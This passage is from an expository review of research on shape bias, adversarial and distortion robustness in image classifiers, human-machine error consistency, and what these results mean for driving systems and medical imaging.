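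A further experiment suggests that ordinary networks already detect features that survive distortion. Mummadi and colleagues froze the ordinary network's filters and tuned only the settings that rescale and shift its feature maps. Tuning on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blur from 43 to 77 per cent, so the frozen filters must have carried much of the necessary information. The method isn't a practical remedy, because the tuning used the same distortion as the test.

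In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on each of 39 kinds of altered photograph, many more than earlier work had covered, and tested them on the 17 datasets from the 2021 retest. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style but fell on noise, blur and similar distortions. The study's design partly explains the rise, but not the fall, because one of the five style datasets consists of the same conflicting pictures used to measure shape bias.

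One of the most helpful alterations was a warp that makes parts of an object narrower and other parts wider. It raised accuracy on the noise and blur group from 43.0 to 48.7 per cent, even though warping adds no noise or blur to a picture. But accuracy on clean photographs also rose, from 89 to 95 per cent, and the altered training sets were twice as large as the original, so the gain may only reflect that the network learned the classes better.

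Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 and found that those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. They also mention a ResNet-50 trained with 100 million additional images that generally performed better than the standard version but had the same shape bias, 21 per cent. So a network can improve without becoming more human-like in this respect.

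### Evidence for a link

Some training methods increase both shape bias and robustness. Lu and colleagues reported in May 2026 that training networks in a way that imitates infant vision increased their shape bias and made them more resistant to both distortions and adversarial images. *ODF-Net* (2026) cites a method by Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues that encourages networks to learn consistent shapes and also improved their robustness to common distortions. These results don't show which part of the training produced the robustness, and in Lu's case the training images changed, as they do in restyling.

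One way to avoid this problem is to train models on human judgements of similarity. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes a model that learned to imitate such judgements and could then generate as many new ones as the researchers needed. Vision models aligned with these judgements became more accurate and more robust to unfamiliar kinds of image on many tasks. This is better evidence that being more human-like can itself help, because the training added human judgement rather than a distortion. However, the judgements concern how things relate to one another, such as a dog being more like a wolf than a lorry, and don't specify that a network should rely more on outlines than on texture.

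In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate how many independent directions of variation there are among all the possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so the maximum is 3,072. By their measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions, while the images that an ordinary network accepts vary in about 3,060. These images fill nearly all of image space, so any photograph of a dog lies very close to an image the network would classify as a cat.

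In tests of 18 networks, the more a network resisted adversarial images, the less varied were the images it accepted as belonging to a class. For the most robust network, those images varied in only about 250 directions. One network was 71 per cent accurate under attack, and some of the images it accepted as horses, dogs and deer looked like those animals to people.

The correlation is striking, but the method may exaggerate it. The team found accepted images by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. A fragile network becomes confident after only a tiny change, so the result is still mostly noise, which varies in every direction. The number of directions in which accepted images vary may therefore partly measure fragility. That number also doesn't show whether a network relies on outlines, textures or anything else.

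Robust networks also sort unusual images quite differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed. One network might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks in the study matched people's choices on 49 to 51 per cent of trials, whereas the majority choice of other people matched them on 85 to 87 per cent.

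The four networks had to average 50 per cent, because on every picture exactly one network of the pair could match the person. One network could still have done better than the others, but none did. Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the general gap. They agreed with individual people 67 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent between two people, and the more robust ones agreed with people no more often than the rest. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) similarly reports, from brain recordings, that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the monkey visual cortex than ordinary networks.

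### Three kinds of robustness

"Robustness" covers several properties, and a method can improve one without improving the others. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the random noise in a picture but may not undo an adversarial change, even though the attacker has to keep the change to each pixel small, commonly within 8 of 255 brightness levels.

Even a small geometric change can exceed that limit. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel changes pixels at the edge between dog and wall, the example from the first section, by 180 levels. A network could therefore withstand every permitted adversarial change and still have no protection against a shifted, rotated or stretched photograph.

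Robustness to small brightness changes can conflict with robustness to shifts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simple task with two classes. To illustrate, suppose one pixel is reliably 20 levels brighter in class A than in class B. Ten thousand other pixels vary at random by about 20 levels and are only 1 level brighter in class A on average. A network can use the single strong pixel or the average of all the weak ones. If an attacker darkens every pixel of a class A image by 4 levels, the average points to class B, but the strong pixel still gives the right answer. If the attacker shifts the image by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, the strong pixel can land in any of 49 places, where it is hard to tell from its neighbours, but the average barely changes and still identifies the class.

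Photographs contain large outlines that may survive both attacks, so the proof does not make the conflict unavoidable in practice. Still, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that adding rotated and shifted copies to the training images gave fairly little protection against the worst rotations and shifts. They also found that the usual way of finding adversarial changes, which follows the network's calculations step by step, could not reliably find those worst cases. Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy under adversarial attack was unrelated to accuracy on most of their other tests. A claim that human-like features make a network "robust" therefore needs to specify the kind of robustness.

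### How far adversarial accuracy can rise

For adversarial images, even the highest possible score is uncertain. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of CIFAR-10-style data and fitted a formula to their errors under attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

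N is the number of adjustable weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants the team estimated from the results. The loss cannot fall below E, however large N and D become, and E corresponds to an accuracy of about 90 per cent. The team's best network reached 73.7 per cent, a record at the time, and 93.7 per cent on unaltered images. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, up to a billion times as many as that network needed. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, and the estimate assumes that training methods stay the same.

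To find out what makes up the last 10 per cent, the researchers examined the 2,629 altered images that their network misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to name the object in each image. By the researchers' criteria, 727 images no longer showed the labelled object clearly enough to be fair tests. In 39 per cent of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the object, such as a horse, had come to look like something else. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.5 per cent.

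The average person would score 90.5 per cent on the full set if people correctly named every image that the network got right. That matches the formula's limit, but results from three raters who knew the purpose of the study are weak evidence of how accurate people can be. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the raters misnamed some of them before the attack. Also, no one designed the changes to fool these raters.

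Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels instead of 8, the best of the four networks in Reznik's study scored 62.3 per cent under attack and 79.7 per cent without an attack.

Bartoldson's results make it harder to use people as the standard. Tests normally keep the original photograph's label, so they count "cat" as an error even when people also see a cat in the altered image. For strongly altered images, experimenters should ask people what they see in the altered version, and exclude or relabel images whose apparent subject has changed. They should also measure how often people agree with one another. On Reznik's pictures, a network that agreed with individual people 81 per cent of the time would match them as often as another person does, so a target of 100 per cent would make no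 sense. Agreement with people is the right goal only when their judgement decides the correct answer. For a blurred photograph of a wolf, the correct answer is "wolf" even if most people say "dog".

### When a person checks a machine

Making machines err like people has a cost if a person is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine are each right on 90 per cent of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If their error consistency (κ) is 0.2, the calculation runs as follows:

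expected agreement = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

observed agreement = 0.82 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.856

exactly one wrong = 1 − 0.856 = 0.144, or 0.072 for each

both wrong = 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.028

So both fail on 2.8 per cent of images, almost three times as many as if their errors were independent. At a κ of 0.5, both would fail on 5.5 per cent. They disagree on another 14.4 per cent of images, so the pair's error rate is as low as 2.8 per cent only if someone resolves every disagreement correctly.

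Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured the benefit of combining answers from people and neural networks on distorted photographs. They applied four levels of phase noise to 1,200 photographs from the usual 16 categories. 145 people classified the images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks, with varying amounts of training on the noise, classified the same images. A statistical model combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each.

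The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's confidence and a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. (These are correlations between underlying confidence scores, so they are not comparable with κ.) Because a person's confidence was less correlated with a network's, combining their answers often gave better results than combining those of two people or two networks. A network could improve a person's answers more than a second person could, even if the network was less accurate. The benefit disappeared when the person and the network differed too much in accuracy, as sometimes happened with AlexNet.

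Confidence ratings contributed much of the gain. At the strongest noise, a model that combined only the labels chosen by a person and a network was right 63.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 74.8 per cent when it also used their confidence scores and allowed for typical mistakes in each category.

No one in this experiment saw the machine's answer before giving their own. A doctor or a driver who does see it may weigh it badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who treat a machine's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. With the numbers above, such a person doing a yes-or-no task would expect a shared answer to be wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time (0.01/0.82). If κ is 0.2, it is wrong 3.3 per cent of the time (0.028/0.856).

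Steyvers and colleagues note that the goal of modelling human vision conflicts with the goal of giving people useful advice. A network that fails on the same foggy photographs as its human supervisor is a better model of the supervisor's vision, but it is less useful for catching the supervisor's mistakes.

### From test images to cars and clinics

Most of these experiments use single photographs with one main object and distortions added by a program. A driving system has a stream of video, often from several cameras, and sometimes radar or laser sensors that measure distance directly. Averaging nine frames of a still scene cuts independent noise to a third. Fog, a dirty lens or an overturned lorry stays the same from one frame to the next, so more frames help much less. Extra sensors, like a person paired with a machine, help most when they fail on different occasions, but dense fog can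 weaken both a camera and a laser scanner.

Simulated weather is also only an approximation. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a program that lowers the contrast of a whole photograph fades both equally. The results for noise-trained networks are more encouraging because these networks did better on photographs of vehicles in real rain, snow and fog, though they only had to name the vehicle. Lens distortion may be easier to handle than the laboratory results on warped pictures suggest, because a camera's lens bends every image the same way, so engineers can measure the distortion once and reverse it.

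When a network is trained for a specific task, the features it should use and the people it should be compared with depend on that task. A texture that is a misleading shortcut on ImageNet may be a sign of disease in a chest X-ray. A network that reads chest X-rays should be compared with radiologists who have as much time and as many views as they would have at work. A useful test would change one thing that varies in practice, such as the scanner or the patient's position, and compare how much accuracy the radiologists and the network each lose.

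Researchers cannot calculate a car's accident rate from how well it classifies objects. A car may classify a bus as a lorry and still brake in time, or classify every object correctly but miscalculate how fast a cyclist is approaching. The risk also depends on how often difficult conditions occur, whether the car slows down in them, and whether another sensor or the driver detects the error. To estimate the risk, researchers need records of missed obstacles, late braking and collisions from the complete system, in fog and in clear weather, with the distance driven in each.
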